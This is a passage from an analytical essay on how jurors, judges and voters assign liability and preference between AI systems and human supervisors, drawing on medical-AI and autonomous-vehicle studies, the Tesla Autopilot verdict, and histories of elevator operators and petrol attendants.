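Doctors have feared that following unusual advice from AI would expose them to malpractice claims. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a test of this fear on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Of these, 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

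Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment. They surveyed American adults in 2023, when language models were far weaker than today's, and analysed 1,202 responses. The average American ratings in the two experiments were:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose the patient received | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
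|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose | Accepts | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In both experiments, the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose received the lowest ratings. She had both given an unusual dose and disagreed with the AI, but the effects of these two choices can be separated. In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not she agreed with the AI. In 2023, the increases were only 0.42 and 0.29 points.

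Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more. The later survey suggests the opposite, but it used a different panel and excluded nearly half of its American participants, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Even the worst-rated doctor in 2023 scored above the middle of the scale. These ratings show which decisions jurors find easier to defend, but not how often they would find a doctor liable.

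Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and don't use lay juries in these cases. The physicians rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31, while German laypeople rated them at 5.24 and 4.73. The preference for a doctor who accepts standard advice therefore extends beyond Americans and people without medical training.

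All four versions of the story end in harm, because a malpractice claim requires it. A doctor who overrules bad advice and saves her patient never goes before a jury, so jurors see only the overrides that went wrong. This gives doctors another reason to defer to software even when they doubt it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did so when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did so when the AI had found it.

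AI can therefore help or hurt a radiologist's defence, depending on how many of the bleeds she missed it had flagged. Suppose it had flagged a quarter of them. Jurors would side with the patient in about 75% of the flagged cases and 50% of the rest, an average of 56%, the same as without AI. If the AI had flagged more than a quarter, her misses would be harder to defend on average than without AI. The hospital could still lose fewer cases overall if the AI helped her miss fewer bleeds.

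Jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when told how often the AI made mistakes. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to treat AI as magic. A hospital that measures its software's error rates may have useful evidence in court and a better idea of when to trust the software.

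### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on the experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she looked both before and after.

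*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she did two. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, and the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of independent judgment, or may have given her credit for looking twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

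The second reading takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that practices face a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* gives an average payment of $344,197 in radiology malpractice cases from 2010 to 2025. If the second reading lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points, it saves about $75,000 per suit on average. At $240 an hour, three more minutes on a scan cost $12, so the practice would break even if it faced one such suit for every 6,250 scans.

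At one suit for every 50,000 scans, the practice would spend $600,000 on extra readings to save $75,000. It might still choose two readings if they helped patients. But in an earlier medical experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many then switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The research team also doesn't know whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

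All of these designs include a doctor, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital let software read scans alone. Bernstein's first experiment includes a comparison without AI, so it can show whether using software makes a hospital's doctors harder to defend. Tobia and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't cover doctors who receive no AI advice, so those results can't show whether a hospital would be safer without the software.

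In two studies led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim and published in 2026, people considered a medical mishap that involved either AI or only a human physician. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider suing when AI was involved. The reaction was weaker when physicians seemed to work actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

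This supports the idea that visible supervision can reduce a hospital's liability. It also suggests that people considering whether to sue care about what the doctor did. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that even a brief check by a judge satisfied people assessing a court's fairness. A patient's lawyer can ask how long the doctor spent on the scan, so a nominal check may reassure the public and still look bad at trial.

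### Judges and the driverless taxi

The best evidence on harm done by a machine acting alone involves cars. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave written cases to 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at judicial conferences in the United States and Canada. In the cases, a taxi hit a pedestrian after a flash of light from a mirrored building fooled either a human driver's eyes or the sensors of a fully driverless car. The judges read that the same company owned both kinds of taxi and that both had similar accident rates.

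In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. They assigned the taxi an average of 52% if it was driverless and 43% if a person drove it. This difference can decide whether the pedestrian gets anything, because in these states she recovers nothing if she is more to blame than the taxi. The share of judges who put at least half the fault on the taxi was 67% when it was driverless and 51% when a person drove it.

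The researchers gave some of the human drivers names. Judges assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie, and Bonnie's figure was not reliably different from the driverless car's 52%. Some judges may have been biased against the machine, but they also blamed Bonnie more because of her name.

The judges' awards in the second experiment are harder to defend as sound judgment. The taxi company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to decide how much to award for pain and suffering. The injuries were identical, with neck stiffness, headaches and numbness that were likely to last. Judges awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi was driverless and $256,000 if a person drove it. An earlier account by the researchers, *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* in The Volokh Conspiracy, gave averages of $340,000 and $243,000. It covered 933 judges across both experiments,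 fewer than the published study.

The median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical judge did not award more against the driverless taxi. The difference came from very low and very high awards. Twenty-one judges awarded nothing against the human-driven taxi, compared with nine for the driverless one, and awards of $1 million or more were somewhat more common against the driverless taxi. Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one, while Democrats awarded $430,000 and $409,000. These averages are imprecise because they come from only 86 Republicans and 135 Democrats, but the added penalty for the driverless taxi differed significantly between the parties.

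Rachlinski and Wistrich consider innocent explanations. Judges may have assigned the driverless car more fault because they expected it to avoid more accidents, or because they blamed engineers for poor testing more than they would blame a driver for a moment's inattention. Either reason could justify assigning more fault, but not a larger award for the same headaches. Some judges, however, may have imagined that the driverless car hit harder because it never braked.

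Laypeople react similarly. In four experiments by Liu and Du, people judged crashes caused by automation more harshly than crashes caused by people, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. Legislation can reflect the same attitude. When Germany legalised automated vehicles, it doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries.

### How much safer a machine must be

Driverless taxis can offset the higher awards by injuring fewer people. If human-driven taxis injure 100 people and each award is $256,000, the company pays $25.6 million. At $330,000 an award, it would pay the same total if driverless taxis injured about 78 people. Based on the published awards alone, driverless taxis therefore need to cause 22% fewer such injuries. Using the earlier averages, they would need to cause 29% fewer.

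The threshold rises if the injured people are partly at fault. If the company pays 52% of each award involving a driverless taxi and 43% of each award involving a human driver, the average payments are about $172,000 and $110,000, and the driverless taxis need to injure 36% fewer people. These figures leave out pedestrians who would get nothing because a judge found them mostly to blame, which would happen more often with human drivers.

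Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is well past both thresholds. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). If there were 18 injuries instead of the 100 caused by human drivers, the company would pay $5.9 million at the judges' driverless rate instead of $25.6 million. The average award against a robotaxi would have to reach about $1.4 million for the two totals to be equal.

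The figures in this comparison measure different things. Waymo's figure counts crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, while the judges considered one injury for which the company was responsible. The remaining crashes may be more or less serious than those the cars avoid. The judges awarded compensation only for pain and suffering, but a real award can also include medical bills, lost earnings and punitive damages. One very large verdict could outweigh savings from hundreds of smaller cases.

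The comparison is also between two taxis owned by the same company, so it leaves out private drivers. Many private drivers have little insurance and few assets, so people they injure often can't collect the full value of their claims. A large robotaxi company can pay in full, so it may pay more per injury than private drivers do, even if judges treat it no more harshly.

Most importantly for human supervision, the judges compared a human driver with a machine, not a supervised machine with an unsupervised one. Their awards could help a taxi company decide whether to buy driverless cars, but not whether to put safety drivers in them.

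### When people and machines share control

In an experiment by Awad and colleagues, which Rachlinski and Wistrich review, people blamed the machine driving a car less when it shared control with a human and both made mistakes. Another experiment in their review found that people blamed humans more than machines for a deadly accident, across four levels of automation. But a smaller study found no difference, and another found that blame moved from the driver to the car as automation increased.

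In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied how people assign fault when a machine hands control to a person just before something goes wrong. One set of experiments involved the crash of a partly automated car, and another involved a racially biased bail decision to which an algorithm had contributed. Participants put most of the fault on the person who had received control, even when that person probably could not have performed adequately. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between the two people.

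The more participants saw someone as capable of acting morally, the more fault they assigned to her. Most people think software has little of this capacity, so the nearest person can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for the machine's failure, in court as well as in accident reports. Teaching participants how hard it is to take over from a machine partly corrected this bias toward blaming the person.

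These findings seem to contradict the judges' harshness towards driverless cars. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people expect an automated system to perform better than a human, so a system that fails alone has fallen short of that expectation. When it fails alongside a person, they blame the person for not using it properly, much as Bernstein's mock jurors blamed a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI.

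If this is right, adding a human supervisor moves blame from the machine to that person. Suppose jurors assign 70% of the fault for a $1 million injury to the supervisor and 30% to the company that made the car. If the supervisor is the company's employee, the company pays the full $1 million. If she is a customer and each party pays only its own share, the company pays $300,000. Some states apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from either party. In those states, the company may pay $1 million even though the customer was mainly at fault.

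This gives carmakers an incentive to sell cars that drive themselves most of the time while telling owners to supervise. A car that its owner must watch constantly may be no safer than a fully automated one, but the owner shares the blame if it causes harm. That is a reason not to leave the safety of such cars to juries alone.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a Florida jury decided a case about a 2019 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a system that requires constant human supervision. The driver was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

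The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports total compensation of $129 million and punitive damages of $200 million against Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation is about $43 million, so its total, including the punitive damages, is $243 million.

The crash might not have happened if the driver had been watching the road, and the driver's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. But the punitive damages were more than twice that amount. Tesla still faced a huge verdict because the jury could also punish it for how it had designed and sold the system.

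Mike Nelson, a lawyer who wasn't involved in the case, told a webinar that feelings about Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, might have influenced the verdict, though he said it is hard to know what jurors were thinking. One verdict against a famous defendant is weak evidence of what other companies would face. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, so the final sum could still be lower.

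### Where blame for the machine goes

Jurors may want to blame the software, but a court can't order software to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, examined who bears that blame instead. They gave 199 American mock jurors two of four cases each, all involving generative AI. In one, a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos helped convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her. The others concerned a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

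Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers defined such a shift.

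Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 30% to the user and 20% to the AI. If the AI's share goes entirely to the company, the company ends up with 60%. If the juror instead divides it in proportion to the other shares, the company ends up with 50%, the user 37.5% and the victim 12.5%. On a $100,000 loss, the victim could recover at most $90,000 under the first method and $87,500 under the second. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars recovery, she would recover nothing under either method.

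The experiment also tested whether jurors adjust the percentages of fault when they know that a small change could leave the victim with no compensation. Participants saw a calculator that showed what each party would pay under the rule they had learned. They rarely changed the percentages enough to cross a legal threshold, and those who did gave reasons unrelated to the money. Jurors therefore won't necessarily raise a company's share just because the victim would otherwise get nothing.

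Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow use of joint and several liability against those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect full damages from a solvent company even if jurors had blamed a user who can't pay. This would make unsupervised software more expensive for companies, but also weaken their incentive to have customers do the supervising. Colorado's rule for discrimination cases instead divides liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault.

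### Claims that jurors won't hear

A juror can influence a company only if an injured person, or someone acting for her, has the right to sue and have a jury decide the case. Officials enforce most of the new rules in Colorado and California, so a tenant in Denver whose landlord ignores her request for human review can't ask a jury for damages under Colorado's act.

A jury may not decide an official's lawsuit either. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court held that defendants facing civil penalties for deceptive trade practices had no right to a jury trial, and breaches of the new act fall into that category. Officials decide which cases to bring, and a judge or agency usually decides the outcome, so jurors' feelings about machines have little effect.

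A landlord's expected liability is the chance that the state takes action multiplied by the likely penalty. Jurors matter more when software physically injures someone or when a worker or tenant can sue for discrimination under an older law. Most of those cases still settle, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### A comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares what jurors would make a company pay for the same injury by the same machine with and without a human supervisor. In a Korean project listed in the AEA RCT Registry, 6,200 adults are to divide fault and set damages for traffic accidents. The accidents vary in whether the defendant's car was human-driven or fully autonomous, and in whether the autonomous car was better than human drivers or only as good. But the design does not include an autonomous car with a human supervisor.

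A direct test would need at least three versions of the same crash: one with a driverless taxi, one with an attentive safety driver who couldn't prevent the accident, and one with a safety driver who was looking at her phone. Participants would have to set the company's total payment as well as divide the blame, since the company usually pays its employee's share. If they awarded $330,000 in the first case and $280,000 in the second, an attentive driver would save the company $50,000 per injury. If they awarded $500,000 in the third, an inattentive driver would add $170,000 to the driverless award, more than three times what an attentive one saves.

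## Whether the preferences will last and whether they justify the rules

Voters and jurors may stop insisting on human involvement as they get used to machines. Most AI rules are too new to test this, but rules requiring lift operators and petrol attendants have a longer history. Neither job involved making decisions about people, so that history is better evidence about staffing rules than about human review rules.

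### Two forecasts

Cary Coglianese predicts in The Regulatory Review that calls for human decisions may fade, and that people may sometimes demand a right to machine decisions instead. He expects machines to make fewer errors than officials in many areas, and designers can correct a biased program more easily than a biased person. He also thinks many people already like automation when it saves them trouble. For example, the online car dealer Carvana boasts in its commercials about the technology it uses to buy customers' used cars.

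The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every task more productively than people. Some would remain because leaving people idle would be wasteful. Other work would remain because customers value having a human do it. Chess has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, because spectators want to watch people compete. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel her distress as well as recognise it. Finally, whatever their own preferences, people may believe that a human ought to do certain tasks, such as sentencing a defendant.

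The two forecasts are closer than they seem. Susskind doubts that people would insist on a human doctor or judge no matter how much better the machine became. He thinks a moral objection would survive unlimited improvement only if people gave no weight to results. Chess is a poor model for most decisions that human review rules cover, because its fans enjoy the contest itself, while a loan applicant mainly wants the loan.

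### How lift operators disappeared

Lifts that needed no operator existed by 1900, but the public took more than 50 years to accept them. The historian Lee Gray, interviewed in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), describes people stepping into an automatic lift, seeing nobody at the controls and walking straight out. Yet lifts with operators were not especially safe. The operators closed the doors by hand, and a passenger who tripped while jumping aboard could be caught half inside a moving car.

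In 1945, New York's elevator operators went on strike. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their desks, and the city lost $100 million in taxes. Building owners then demanded an alternative to operators. To reassure passengers, manufacturers ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone, and installed recorded voices and a red stop button.

For a while, some lift operators stayed on only to reassure passengers. In 1954 The New Yorker reported that owners of new buildings would keep operators in their automatic lifts until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing", according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. The operators' union in Chicago had campaigned against automatic lifts in 1953. According to a clipping in the Pessimists Archive, the union's president told tenants that their rents wouldn't fall and that operators prevented robberies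 and assaults.

The union's second point had some merit. By 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty lift and waited for a group, according to a news story reposted by Realtime1960s. They feared other passengers rather than the lift itself, and some newer buildings had installed television cameras in response. By then the city had 10,000 lift operators, down from 35,000 in 1950.

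This history supports Coglianese, although the change took much longer than the technology did. Passengers could see that the lifts worked, and owners could dismiss operators once tenants no longer needed them. But the case is unusual. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that lift operator is the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that automation has since eliminated. Most of the others survived at least partly because machines couldn't do the whole job, so their survival doesn't show that customers preferred people.

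### Petrol attendants in Oregon and New Jersey

Twenty-three American states prohibited drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1968. By 1992 only Oregon and New Jersey still did. Johnson and Romeo (2000) estimated that the two remaining bans added 3 to 5 cents a gallon to stations' margins and did little to protect small stations, one of the bans' stated aims. Scott (2007) disagreed, arguing in *Fill'er Up* that the bans made good sense.

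Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951, citing fire safety and jobs. Voters kept the ban in 1982 by 58% to 42%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 4, Permit Self-Service Fuel Pumps at Retailers Initiative (1982)*. PEMCO Insurance's *PEMCO Poll Shows Northwest Drivers Disagree on Self-Service Gas Laws* (2012) found that 63% of Oregon drivers still supported it, while 60% of drivers in neighbouring Washington, who were used to serving themselves, opposed such laws. Drivers in both states mostly preferred the system they had grown up with.

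Support for Oregon's full-service gas law then weakened. In PEMCO Insurance's *Full-service gas laws fuel debate among Oregon drivers* (2016), only 51% wanted to keep the law as it was, and 41% would have allowed self-service everywhere. By 2023, 63% of people in another Oregon poll supported the idea of self-service. The polls' questions differed, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

*Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) describes how the state gradually relaxed its ban on self-service. Drivers were being stranded in small towns where the stations had closed for the night, and rural owners couldn't find enough staff. The legislature allowed self-service in rural areas, first at night and later at all hours. The fire marshal then suspended the ban during wildfires, heat waves and the pandemic. Each exception gave more drivers a chance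 to try self-service and made it harder to argue that it was dangerous. The governor signed a statewide law in August 2023, although nine of the Senate's 17 Democrats had voted against it out of concern for jobs.

Support for New Jersey's rule that attendants must pump drivers' petrol has barely changed, from 63% of voters in 2012 to 64% in June 2026, according to FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026). New Jersey drivers can serve themselves in New York or Pennsylvania, so they aren't simply unfamiliar with the alternative. Young voters were slightly more supportive than pensioners, though the age groups were small and the pollster advises caution. Huq suspects that the demand for human decisions might die out with an older generation, but the poll gives no sign of this happening to support for the petrol rule.

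WPG Talk Radio reported that in 2022 the president of the state's Senate declined to advance a self-service bill but said he would reconsider if he saw convincing polling. This is an unusually clear example of voters keeping a staffing rule in place.

The same people might behave differently as customers. In the Monmouth University Poll (2022), 70% of New Jersey residents said they would pump their own petrol if full service cost 15 cents a gallon more, and 26% said they would pay for the attendant. Yet 60% opposed letting stations get rid of attendants, while 54% favoured allowing self-service if every station had to keep one. Many people evidently want an attendant to be available even if they would rarely use one.

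The ban could still be worth its cost to most drivers. Knee Regulatory Research Center (2026) expects that lifting it would cut prices by about 4.4 cents a gallon, so a driver who buys 500 gallons a year over 40 visits would save $22, or 55 cents a visit. Some of the 70% who wouldn't pay 15 cents a gallon might pay 4.4 cents to stay in the car when it rains. The state has about 7,000 attendants. If its drivers buy 4 billion gallons a year, the ban costs them about $176 million a year, or $25,000 a year per attendant, which is expensive if the main purpose is to protect jobs.

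### Robotaxis and the freeway ban

Robotaxis are a more recent test, and passengers can judge them from experience, as they could with lifts. In early 2025 the motorists' organisation AAA found that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. This shows that there is a large market, but those passengers chose to ride, and the average person may still be afraid.

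People who live near the cars may also come to trust them. In *Perceptions and Expectations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Penmetsa and colleagues analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing self-driving cars. Those who had encountered the cars expected greater safety benefits than those who hadn't. But the test cars usually had a person behind the wheel, and people who liked the technology may have been more likely to notice them. Polling the same residents before robotaxis arrive and again a year later would be a better test.

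Trust can also fall. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove onto a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier fixes. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 closure involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

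Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

A regulator can justify the ban even though Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An average can hide a specific fault, and injury figures don't include a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone. The cars also run on the same software, so when three of them ignore a row of cones, the rest of the fleet may well do the same. We learn much less about other drivers when one person makes that mistake. A regulator therefore has a good reason to act on near misses by machines that it would tolerate from individual people.

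Officials, not voters or jurors, imposed the ban, and it limits where the cars may go but doesn't require a human driver. So it shows that incidents can bring back restrictions on a machine with a good record, but not that the public wants human drivers back.

### Which preferences should fade

Whether a preference for humans lasts should depend on what people want the human for. Suppose an applicant can choose between a human decision and a machine decision. Let *V* be what a human decision is worth to her apart from its accuracy, for instance because someone hears her and answers for the result. Let *D* be the harm of a wrong decision, *m* and *h* the error rates she expects from the machine and the human, and *K* the extra cost of the human, including delay. She should choose the human if

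*V* + *D* × (*m* − *h*) > *K*

If she cares only about accuracy, *V* is zero, and her preference should disappear once the machine is nearly as accurate as the human. If she also values being heard, her preference can last after the machine becomes more accurate, though perhaps only while the gap is small. Suppose a hearing is worth $10 to her, an error would cost her $500 and the human costs an extra $6.67. She should switch to the machine once its error rate is more than about 0.7 percentage points lower than the human's. Accuracy matters more when the stakes are higher, so a preference for human judges in serious cases will last only if people also value a human much more in those cases.

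The formula uses the error rates a person believes, which may be out of date. Lift passengers got new evidence about those rates with every ride. Someone refused a loan never learns whether she would have repaid it, so she may distrust lending software long after it has improved. Preferences based on accuracy should therefore fade fastest in transport, where people can see the results, and more slowly in lending, hiring and parole.

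The evidence on courts suggests that part of the preference will fade. If the estimates by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia are right, removing doubts about the bail algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness would shrink its fairness gap from 0.58 points to about 0.26. Even the wish to be heard may not require a human, since participants valued a hearing before a computer about as much as one before a person. The wish for someone to answer for the decision seems likely to last longer, because better software doesn't provide anyone to do that.

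Many Europeans who think AI can make accurate decisions at work still want to ban fully automated ones, so the preference there seems to rest less on accuracy. In medicine, whether the preference lasts probably depends on the task. Patients who want a doctor to read their scans mostly seem to expect a better reading, and they may stop insisting on a doctor once software reads scans better alone than with one. They have less reason to stop wanting a person to tell them they have cancer and discuss what to do.

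The evidence is thinnest for loans and insurance. Most people probably want a correct decision, or simply a favourable one, and a way to object if they don't get it. If so, demand for a person to make every decision should decline, while demand for an appeal to a person should last longer. At petrol stations and checkouts, people like the service, but Monmouth's results suggest many would give it up for a small saving.

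### When a majority makes everyone pay

A lasting preference may not justify a law. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants would each pay $10 to have a person decide their case, the other 40 don't care, and each human decision costs $6.67. If a law requires human decisions for everyone and spreads the cost evenly, the 60 gain $3.33 each and the 40 lose $6.67 each. The law would pass a vote by 60 to 40, but its total cost would be $667 and its total benefit $600. If only the 60 got human decisions, the cost would fall to $400 and the benefit would still be $600.

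Democracies often make people pay for things that only a majority enjoys, such as parks. That is fine in principle, and a majority that likes human cashiers may reasonably vote for a rule that keeps some. But legislators should weigh that preference against other uses of the money, and drop the rule if the preference fades or the rule becomes too expensive.

If people have a right to a human decision, it protects the one applicant in 100 who wants a human, even if the other 99 prefer software and object to the cost. Such a right doesn't depend on public opinion, so its defenders appeal to the need to give reasons, answerability and dignity instead of popularity.

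It also matters whether people's preferences are about decisions that affect themselves or others. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people will have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences can give some people more than an equal say over other people's lives. Most people who answer a poll about parole will never face a parole board. If prisoners preferred an accurate program to a hostile official, the public's preference for the official would be a weak reason to make him decide their cases.

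Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about equal citizenship strengthens the case for following the public's preferences in criminal trials, but in a mortgage decision the applicant's own wishes should count for much more than her neighbours'.

### Preferences based on mistakes or prejudice

Some people want a human involved because they wrongly think a human will make fewer mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that social policy should follow people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. On this view, if a patient wants a doctor to check the software's reading because she expects a more accurate diagnosis, her true preference is for accuracy. Requiring the doctor's check goes against that preference if it makes the reading worse.

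This argument is easy to abuse, because a company can always claim that its critics would agree with it if they understood the technology. The company should therefore have to prove that its software is more accurate for the people it will be used on, including those with unusual cases. It also shouldn't assume that people care only about accuracy, because a patient who knows the error rates and still wants a doctor isn't making a mistake.

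Even mistaken fears can justify a temporary requirement for human supervision. If patients would skip a cancer screening read by software alone, a doctor who reassures them may save lives even if she never improves a reading. Operators who stayed in automatic lifts in the 1950s reassured passengers in a similar way. But legislatures should give such a rule an end date, and nobody should tell patients that the doctor catches errors if she doesn't.

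Prejudice is a more serious problem. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that a white mother could not lose custody of her child because others might disapprove of her marriage to a Black man. The Court said that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". Disliking software isn't itself this kind of bias, because it doesn't treat any group of people as inferior. But some people may want a human to decide because they expect that person to favour people like them. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals who decided alone favoured German applicants. A German applicant might therefore benefit from asking for a human decision, which would put an Italian applicant at a disadvantage. A legislature shouldn't count that advantage as a benefit of human review.

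### Choosing a human

Letting people opt in to dealing with a human avoids much of the conflict between those who want to and those who don't. Oregon now does this for petrol. According to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, stations in 16 counties may offer self-service at up to half their pumps, but only while an attendant is available at the others, and they must charge the same price for both. In 20 rural counties, drivers may serve themselves at any time. Stations with an employee on duty must still help disabled drivers, which protects those who most need an attendant without making everyone use one.

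The equal price is a compromise. Drivers who serve themselves still help to pay for the attendants, and no one saves money by pumping their own gas. A month after the change, the owner of one station in Bend told KTVZ that his staff were still serving most customers (*"We're here to help"*). A price difference would show more clearly who values the service, but some people who need it could not afford it.

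Charging extra for human service at a petrol station would be acceptable as long as disabled drivers didn't have to pay. Charging for human review of a benefits claim or a dismissal would be much harder to defend, because the people with most to lose often have the least money. An agency or employer should therefore provide the review free and treat it as part of the cost of using the software.

People can opt in to human involvement before the decision, as the White House's abandoned *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed, or afterwards, as under Britain's new rule. Opting in beforehand suits someone with an unusual case who expects the software to handle it badly. Opting in afterwards is cheaper for the deployer but helps less when the damage is immediate.

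A legal right to choose a human helps little if people don't know about it or the human takes weeks to reply. The Chronicle reported a similar concern about petrol stations from Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, who warned that widespread violations of the attendant requirement would defeat the law's purpose of giving people options. An opt-in law for decisions about people would need to require the offer of a human to appear in the refusal letter, set a deadline for the human's answer, and prohibit the deployer from holding a request against the applicant. It should also suspend serious consequences, such as eviction, until the reviewer has finished.

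Even a well-designed choice isn't always enough. An employee may be afraid to ask for human review if she thinks her manager will resent it, and a patient in a coma can't ask at all. In such cases, a law could make human review the default and let people decline it when they can choose freely.

Some decisions affect people who have no chance to opt in. A family beside a railway, for example, can't choose whether the next freight train has a crew of one or two. A universal rule may be the only way to protect them, but whether it does depends on how many accidents the second crew member prevents, regardless of how many voters want one.
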